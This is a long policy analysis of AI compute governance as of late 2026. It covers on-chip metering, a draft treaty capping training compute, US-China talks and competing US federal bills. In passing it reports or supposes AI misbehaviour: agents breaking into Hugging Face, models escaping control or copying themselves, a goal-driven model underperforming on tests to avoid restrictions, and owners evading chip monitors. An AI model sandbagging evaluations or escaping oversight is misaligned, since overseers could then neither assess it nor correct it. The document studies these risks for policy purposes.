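Location records do have one use for her. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would have to check what happens in the data centres they know about and make sure that nobody has a large one they don't know about. Hundreds of thousands of missing chips would make the second task very difficult. Rehman, who supports a treaty to pause AI development, wants the Commerce Department to be required to keep its chip records so that treaty inspectors could use them later.

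Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants to rein in AI development generally, expressed the basis for the wider agreement well at the hearing. She said that whatever people thought of AI regulation, she hadn't met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). People can agree with her about that without agreeing on anything Bea wants.

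### Measuring what a chip does

Several technologies could help show what chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to working.

| Mechanism | What it could show | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Usable now |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a cluster is training an AI model | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
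| Power monitoring | Whether a site is doing a lot of computing | Usable now for rough detection |
| Meters on the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a developer trained a model in the way it declared | Among the least mature |

The more mature mechanisms depend on equipment around the chip. One is classification software, which analyses power use, network traffic and how busy the processors and memory are. It has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their workloads. Power monitoring is cruder and can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation without other evidence. No published study gives its false alarm rate.

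#### Three kinds of meter

A meter on the chip would address the question more directly. The H100 already has counters that record how many floating-point operations it performs, so adapting them would be the cheapest option. But Nvidia designed them to find faults, and software can access them, so they are a weak defence against an owner who wants to cheat.

A second design would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each would hold an allowance that falls as the chip works, and would stop the chip when the allowance ran out. A circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

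Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B shows how this might enforce a threshold. If regulators had wanted the run to stop at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, they could have divided that number among Meta's 16,384 chips:

10^25 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 6.1 × 10^20 operations per chip

Each chip would have used up its allowance on about day 18, when the whole run reached the threshold, and Meta would then have had to ask for more.

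The third design puts a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. The processor would monitor all the instructions and data going in and out. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but a single failure could defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip. The paper suggests using the existing counters at first, where companies cooperate, and guarantee processors later for cases that need more assurance.

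Even a perfect count wouldn't show whether chips were training one model or answering millions of questions. An allowance based only on the count would restrict ordinary customers along with dangerous training runs. To limit only training, inspectors would also need evidence about the work, such as proof that a declared training run produced a particular model. The mechanism for providing that proof is among the furthest from being ready.

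#### How long it would take

By one estimate in the paper, metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years before enough chips had it. If the leading chip companies started now, the meters would become widespread between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The paper also warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated in the meantime, so persuading a few companies would no longer be enough.

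The outlook depends partly on how much security an agreement needs. The paper argues that governments should aim for chips that show evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is more hopeful and outlines workable ways to verify international agreements, including confidential computing, which could let inspectors check facts about a computation without seeing its private data. Harack also thinks investing now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

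The Chip Security Act wouldn't require meters of this kind. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. Alice would have good reason to support this, because a smuggled chip is worth much less if it can't get a licence. Bea would want the licence to limit the size of the model the chip may help train, and she needs the meter for that.

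## A proposed treaty that would ban training above a threshold

California and the EU let a developer train a model of any size if it does the required paperwork and testing. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned about misaligned AI, would make large training runs illegal everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one.

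The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition depends on what a system can do, so nobody would have to establish what goals any model has. But Scher and colleagues say they want a halt mainly because they fear misaligned AI taking over. They think people who don't share that fear might still support a halt, because it would also slow misuse, mass unemployment and dangerous shifts in military power.

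### The limits on training

Under the proposed treaty, anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP.

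Many existing models exceed the limit, and people have downloaded some of them. The treaty would let people keep running these models but forbid training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the proposed limit | Current thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7 × 10^23 | 0.7 | None |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.2 | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 | None |
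| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10^24 | 5 | None |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 | EU |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | EU and California |

Meta's 67-day training run for Llama 3.1 405B would have broken the treaty before the end of its second day.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much compute it takes to make a dangerous model. They set the threshold slightly below the compute used to train the best downloadable models of mid-2025, because those models seemed safe and the margin leaves some room for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler thought that a measure as crude as compute should trigger only mild requirements. The treaty uses it to trigger a ban, which makes sense only if missing one dangerous model would be far worse than banning many harmless ones.

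Evo 2, which was trained on DNA, might be harmless. The treaty's technical agency could allow training above the limit for medical technology and other work it considers safe. Alice, who fears misuse, might think DNA models should be the last to get an exemption.

A limit on each training run can also fail to cover fine-tuning a smaller model on a larger model's answers. When DeepSeek did this with R1's answers, the fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so it wouldn't even have needed approval under the treaty.

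### Chips, researchers and inspectors

To enforce the limit, governments would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working with low-precision numbers at half their peak speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A small company could exceed the limit with unmonitored chips, but only very slowly.

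Inspectors would then have to tell whether chips were training a model or running one. They could use cameras and power measurements, repeat some of the declared work to see if the results matched, or replace fast network cables with slow ones, because training needs much faster connections than running a model does. If they still couldn't tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The agency would also monitor chip factories, and countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips.

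The treaty would also restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to train one model across many scattered clusters, and the design of faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but consider it unavoidable. If algorithms kept getting three times as efficient every year, home computers could eventually train dangerous models, and they don't want governments monitoring home computers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

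A council consisting at first of only the United States and China would run all this, and each could veto any decision.

### Why the ban falls on training

When a company releases a model, people who fear misuse usually want safeguards such as refusals of dangerous requests and checks on customers. These work only if the company controls the model.

Scher and colleagues expect developers to lose that control. They think today's methods can't reliably give a model a chosen goal or reveal which goals it has. A test might show that a new model was deceiving its developer, but the developer wouldn't know how to fix the model. They also think humanity could probably survive even catastrophic misuse, whereas a takeover by AI would be permanent. Someone who accepts all this has good reason not to start the training run.

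Barnett (2026), who also helped write the treaty, gives a more practical reason in *The Closing Window*. Nobody can prove that a model has been deleted. The parameters of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A normal training run leaves copies on many chips, and the developer might secretly keep one. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch far smaller clusters.

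This argument applies equally if AI has no goals. A model that could show anyone how to start a pandemic would be just as hard to delete, and Alice might well want to forbid its training. But she would want the ban to cover that ability, and would see little reason to stop a model that was only good at law or engineering. Bea, who fears misalignment, might want to stop any sufficiently capable model, because she doesn't know what it would use its abilities for.

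They would also disagree about China. Supporters of export controls want to keep the American lead, and Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give it up. That's a reasonable trade for Bea if a superintelligence would endanger everyone, including the country that built it, but a bad one for someone who mainly fears what the Chinese government would do with obedient AI.

### Keeping the option of a halt

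Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign the treaty soon. Barnett asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they changed their minds later. He describes four groups of ways they could lose that option, 15 in all.

| What could go wrong | Examples | How hard Barnett thinks it would be to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of chips | Smuggling, secret stockpiles, tampering with monitors | Mostly difficult |
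| The compute threshold stops working | Better algorithms, training across scattered clusters | Difficult or almost impossible |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | It leaks, or copies itself to other computers | Almost impossible |
| Politics gets in the way | Dependence on AI, lobbying, refusal of inspections, war | Difficult in some cases, reversible in others |

How long governments have is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The treaty requires no approval for training that uses less than 10^22 FLOP. The compute needed for an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would fall to that level in a little over four years at the slowest estimated rate, or in about 14 months at the fastest.

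Barnett doubts there will be a clear warning before it's too late, so he wants governments to start preparing now. He would have them keep track of chips, sell small buyers cloud access to chips instead of the chips themselves, and keep chipmaking equipment in a few countries. He would also have them fund research on monitoring, make developers report what their models can do, and start exchanging information with China. He thinks all this would cost relatively little.

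Barnett also argues that these preparations would be useful even if no government wanted a halt. A government that wanted to slow AI development, or make every developer use a certain safety method, would need to see what large clusters were doing and know that rival countries were following the same rules. He concludes that the infrastructure for slowing or steering AI is "largely the same" as the infrastructure for halting it.

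But he concedes that this infrastructure is less useful to governments that would settle for much weaker assurance. Comprehensive monitoring of training may be largely irrelevant to laws that make companies pay for harm or report on their own safety plans. This is a large concession, because California's SB 53 and the laws modeled on it are mainly of that kind. Alice can be satisfied with such laws without needing inspectors who can tell training from inference.

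Someone can want to keep an option open without any view about whether AI has goals, but has to think that governments might use the option well. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect restrictions on access to AI to become harsher over time, would have reason to prefer that governments didn't have the option.

### Hidden chips and unwilling governments

The limit is so low that cheating would take few chips. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 300 smuggled H100s, about the size of one typical order, would pass 10^24 FLOP in just over three months. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They would rely on sales records, informants and searches by each country's own police to find the smaller clusters.

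A low limit also gives inspectors some margin for error. To reach 10^26 FLOP in the same three months, a cheater would need 30,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide. Inspectors could miss quite a few small clusters without missing a run on the scale of today's largest. This margin exists only while algorithms stay about as efficient as they are now, so the treaty depends heavily on its research ban.

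Inspections of suspicious sites look weaker. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the council agreed unanimously. Under the draft, the United States or China could veto inspections of its own data centres. Each would still have its spies and satellites, and could leave the treaty if it suspected cheating.

As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb a data centre, even in a country that had never signed. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrict their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. That's plausible for sanctions against a small country, but much harder to believe about an air strike on a country with nuclear weapons, which might cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues model much of their draft on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which didn't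 stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. They also say that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their treaty would have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

### Concentrated power and lost benefits

A government that tracked researchers and controlled nearly all the powerful computers could abuse its position. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

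This reply assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which the treaty's proponents consider unlikely when they argue for it. The two arguments are compatible, since either control or loss of control would be a reason not to build one. But someone who doesn't expect superintelligence for decades would see only the surveillance, and would reasonably reject the trade-off. Other countries might also object to American and Chinese vetoes over their research.

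The treaty would also delay whatever benefits more capable models would bring. Scher and colleagues answer that people could keep using existing models, and that research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, could continue. But they want the halt to last as long as necessary, potentially for decades, so the losses could still be enormous, for example to patients whose cure is delayed by even a few years.

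Letting people use existing models is also riskier than it was when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. They judged that the models of August 2025 weren't obviously able to do much to advance research towards superintelligence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than a year later. The attack doesn't show that the agents could do such research, but the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that some existing models would need monitoring too. The treaty would then be much less appealing as a way to stop new training while leaving everything else running.

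### Chips that pile up during a halt

A halt could also make the restart more dangerous. Suppose factories kept making chips and the world's total AI compute kept growing about fourfold a year, as Kumar and Manning assumed. After five years, the total would be more than 1,000 times as large. When the halt ended, a developer with the same share of the world's chips as before could train a model with 1,000 times the compute of any earlier one. This unused capacity is often called a compute overhang. Without a halt, developers would have reached the same scale through a series of models, and researchers could have learned from each.

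Alice might still welcome the five years as time to improve defences. This is probably the most worrying objection for Bea, because a halt meant to avoid unfamiliar systems could end by producing a very unfamiliar one.

The draft partly answers this objection by letting the council limit how many AI chips factories make each year, allowing only replacements for old chips and modest growth. AI chips typically last a few years, so under a strict limit the stock would stop growing. The restrictions on chip design should also keep new chips from becoming much faster. But the draft doesn't require the council to set a limit, and the United States and China would both have to agree on one. Without a limit, the objection seems largely right. Governments could also raise the training threshold gradually when the halt ended, much as davidad proposed, but Scher and colleagues leave the details of ending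 it open.

A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but a government determined to win a race might expel the inspectors without waiting for its withdrawal to take effect. If all the chips at Colossus 2 could work together at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would reach 10^26 FLOP, 100 times the treaty's limit, in about two days.

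Destroying the chips and dismantling the factories would avoid this problem, since a cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI. They rely instead on inspectors to notice a breach, and on a few large, known sites being easy to disable. They also mention kill switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

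Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban could buy chips and hide them before a treaty took effect.

### A less restrictive treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also draws on the nuclear treaties but would let frontier training continue.

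Belfield's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, 100 times Scher and colleagues', and would rise over time so that it always covered only a few of the largest models. At first, a developer would tell its government about a planned training run. Later it might have to make a detailed case that the run was safe, as the operator of a nuclear power plant does, and eventually wait for approval. Independent testers would examine the finished model before its release.

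An International AI Agency would check that each country enforced rules of this kind. A second agreement, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar countries that failed the check from importing the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this would be a strong incentive, because many steps in making such chips each depend on only one to three companies. Belfield expects the full system to take years or decades to build.

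Belfield's system would allow the 3 × 10^26 FLOP training run that Alice and Bea argued about earlier if the developer satisfied the regulator, but Scher and colleagues' treaty would forbid it because it is 300 times the treaty's limit.

Alice would probably choose Belfield's plan, which covers theft, testing and release. Bea's choice depends on whether she thinks a regulator could recognise a safe training run. Belfield compares approval to the permits that governments give for rocket launches and risky biological experiments. Scher and colleagues respond to such proposals by arguing that nobody, including a regulator, knows how to align advanced AI, so a regulator would have no basis for approval. To justify a ban on training, Bea therefore has to be pessimistic about testing as well as believe that AI will have goals.

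### Talks between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their treaty in stages. The two governments would start with joint declarations and emergency channels, then warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate a ban. At the end of 2026, the governments were somewhere in the first stage.

At a summit in Washington that September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).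 An incident channel is useful to both Alice and Bea, since either country might need to explain quickly that a cyberattack came from an escaped AI agent or a criminal, not from its army.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement is also about how AI is used, so a country could follow it while training models of any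 size.

No public account of these meetings mentions a limit on training compute. The US had tightened its chip controls a few days before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the chip dispute remained unresolved. Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government with this view is unlikely to agree to a ban that would end the lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

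## The 2026 dispute over thresholds in US federal bills

Four proposals for regulating frontier AI reached members of Congress in 2026. Two use California's threshold of 10^26 operations, one would let a federal agency choose which models to cover, and a draft from Anthropic uses the European figure of 10^25. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI czar, attacked the lower threshold as a burden on start-ups. Safety advocates attacked the draft for requiring too little of the companies above the threshold. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules that mostly don't depend on the size of a training run.

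### Four proposals

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It combined the 10^26 threshold with California's revenue test. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Safety groups mostly objected to the draft's provision overriding state laws on AI development for three years. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little in exchange for the powers states would lose.

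In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. What a developer has to do then depends on its size:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report with each new model and tells the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
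- A large developer also publishes and follows a framework that meets federal minimum standards, and pays for a yearly audit. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years.
- A very large developer also hires a licensed evaluator to judge whether its precautions are good enough. The tests here are $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending over three years.

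Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a shorter bill on the same day. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would require a kill switch in the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. A company that ignored the order could pay up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules cover, using a FLOP count or other criteria.

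Anthropic's draft became public in October, when Politico published a confidential text that the company had been circulating to lawmakers.

| Proposal | Which models or developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June | Above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Above 10^26 operations, with three tiers by revenue and spending | Reports, then audits, then licensed evaluators; obey emergency orders |
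| Lieu-Moran bill, July | A federal agency would decide | Keep a kill switch; obey shutdown orders |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Above 10^25 operations | Let outside evaluators check for catastrophic risks; obey court orders |

None of these bills had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

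### What the FRONTIER Act offers each side

People who fear misuse and people who fear misalignment would both get more from the FRONTIER Act than from California's SB 53. The bill's list of catastrophic risks is close to SB 53's, but it counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, whereas SB 53 counts one only if it kills or injures somebody. Under the bill, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that its agents' attack on Hugging Face wasn't a critical safety incident, although the bill doesn't define loss of control.

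The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would need fresh findings to renew it. Ninety days is slightly longer than the entire hypothetical training run that Alice and Bea argued about. The bill would therefore allow the government to stop training, as Bea wanted, but only after an official had found that the danger was imminent.

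Evaluators would probably disagree over the top tier, where they have to decide whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate. The bill defines "adequate" as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $100 billion of benefits and losing control of it would cost $50 trillion. An evaluator who puts the chance of losing control at one in 10,000 calculates an expected loss of $5 billion and approves the precautions. Another, who puts it at one in 100, calculates $500 billion and doesn't. Much of the difference could come from their views on whether AI has goals, even though both are applying the same law to the same model.

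The bill requires an official to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account, and to review it at least every two years. Oddly, the official may only raise it. Bea could therefore get a threshold that rises with the frontier without a new law, but Alice would need Congress to lower it as algorithms improve.

### Who may block a model

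Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department couldn't block a model on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

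In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how the order might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it. Evaluators could also certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

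Anthropic had recent reason to distrust officials. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to keep foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it had to suspend access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. No compute threshold or court was involved. A company that has been through this might well want a judge to review the government's decisions, but that review would also protect less careful companies.

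The safety advocates' complaints were about evaluators, courts and state laws, and changing the FLOP threshold would not have resolved any of them. Hashim considers the draft's rules on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's, though. After several days of criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

### Sacks's objection to 10^25

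Sacks criticized the draft the day after the leak. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He argued that smaller developers would have to pay for rules meant for much more advanced systems, a cost that large companies could absorb more easily.

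He is right that 10^25 is no longer the frontier. On H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed, a training run of that size takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or $17 million at $2.50 an hour. A well-funded start-up can pay that, and the price will keep falling. "Most of Silicon Valley" still looks like an exaggeration, because most start-ups build products on other companies' models and don't train anything close to that size.

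A financial test would solve most of the problem. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering a developer only if it trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A billion dollars would pay for nearly 60 training runs at the compute threshold. A start-up that had saved up for one run would be exempt.

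Sacks's comparison with the leading models also matters more to Bea, whose threshold can rise with the frontier, than to Alice, whose threshold has to fall. Kumar and Manning suggested a threshold of a tenth of the largest training run, which would now be 10^26, the same figure as in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic called 10^26 an acceptable starting point when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

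Moving the threshold might not satisfy Sacks. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval of models. He told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Relying on liability makes more sense if you expect ordinary accidents than if you fear a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay. Amodei wants both safety rules and liability, and says that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

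Both men have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic can afford compliance staff that a new competitor can't, and Sacks has a background in start-up investing. The financial test in Anthropic's June framework weakens the charge that the company wants to burden small rivals, because it would exempt them from the framework's duties.

### A shield for small models

Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked on AI safety at OpenAI, disagreed about compute thresholds in June 2026. Achiam called FLOP thresholds bad policy, while Shavit defended them as a way to protect small models. Either man could hold his view and still believe the risks are real, so their disagreement differs in kind from the one between Sacks and Anthropic.

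The argument for using a compute threshold to shield small developers is similar to the one Transformer made after the veto of SB 1047. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a student training a small model can estimate its compute from the number of parameters and training tokens and see that the law doesn't apply. Compute can serve this purpose even if it is a crude measure of risk, provided that few dangerous models fall below the threshold.

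The shield depends on that proviso and on the drafting, and it weakens as algorithms improve. The FRONTIER Act counts "the original training run" together with any fine-tuning a developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a company publishes the parameters of a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a start-up fine-tunes it with another 10^21. Under one reading of the bill, the start-up would be a frontier developer, although it did less than a hundred-thousandth of the work. The European guidelines avoid this by setting a threshold for modifications of about a third of the original compute. Sacks would have a stronger complaint about the bill's fine-tuning clause than he has about the 10^25 figure.

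A threshold can also change how companies train models. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that large developers have a reason to use less compute to avoid scrutiny, while smaller ones already have to use it sparingly because they can't get more. Both then look for more efficient methods, many of which become public. Compute is expensive, so companies would want efficiency even without a law, and the threshold probably adds only a little pressure. It matters most for a model that would otherwise use slightly more compute than the threshold.

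### Revenue and spending as triggers

Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan have argued for rules triggered by a developer's revenue or spending. These rules would cover the whole company, including its experiments, security and internal use of models. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, an earlier proposal, suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or equipment.

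Accountants already know how to measure revenue, and a developer can't reduce it by using a better algorithm. But the details matter as much as they do for compute. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to pass both its revenue test and its spending test, while Anthropic's June framework requires only one of the two. Four invented developers show the effect:

| Developer | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework | $1 billion a year of spending alone |
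|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, $30 million revenue, $60 million spending a year | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Private lab: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $1.5 billion spending a year | Lowest tier only | Covered | Covered |
| Technology company: 9 × 10^25 FLOP, $5 billion revenue, $6 billion spending a year | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Biology company: 2 × 10^24 FLOP on DNA, $20 million spending a year | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

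The private lab should worry Bea most because it has no customers and might never release a model. If it never did, the FRONTIER Act would not require it to publish a report, only to tell the government about incidents. Anthropic's framework would cover the lab because of the word "or". The technology company would avoid the FRONTIER Act altogether if it kept each model slightly below 10^26, however many it trained and whatever it did with them.

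No trigger based on size helps Alice with the biology company. A spending rule might even be worse for her than a compute rule with a lower threshold for biological models, because a small team can make a specialised model cheaply. She needs a rule based on what the model can do or the data it was trained on.

### Testing as a trigger

In its June framework, Anthropic expects that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests adding a capability threshold later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) compares the goal to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration. A frontier model would go through technical tests, as an aircraft does, and the government could block or reverse its release if it failed. Until then, Amodei had supported laws requiring only transparency, arguing that nobody knew what form the risks would take. He thought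 the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April, had settled that question for cyberattacks.

A capability trigger is closest to what both women care about, but someone has to test the models first. Small companies would lose their protection if every developer had to test every model, so the law needs another trigger to determine which developers must test, and compute or spending is the obvious candidate. Most of the proposals therefore combine the measures.

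The tests also depend on the model's behaviour. Bea worries that a model with goals of its own might perform badly on purpose if it could tell that a good result would lead to restrictions. A model can't change how many operations its training took, so someone who believes that AI has goals has an extra reason to keep a compute threshold, even if tests are otherwise the better measure, while Alice, who doubts that AI has goals, can trust the tests more.

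### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He rejects a general pause, but thinks developers must slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He is especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then help to build still better ones. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, summarises the five principles he wants in law for companies at or near the frontier:

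- Developers would assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers would test models, and could block internal training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as supervisors do in banks.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
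- Developers couldn't train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching progress on safety and security.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research into making future models more capable, but may still use it for safety and security work.

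How much this slows progress depends on how much the new model would have helped. The staff and the old model can keep working during the wait. If the new model would make the research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays the result by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days

as long as the old model couldn't finish the job first. Suppose a piece of research would take 180 days with the old model:

| Speed with the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
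|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| Ten times as fast | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

A 14-day wait hardly matters if the new model doubles the pace of research. If the model makes research ten times as fast, the same wait makes the work take about 70 per cent longer, and a 90-day wait makes it take more than five times as long. The rule therefore restrains fast self-improvement much more than slow progress, which is sensible for a speed limit.

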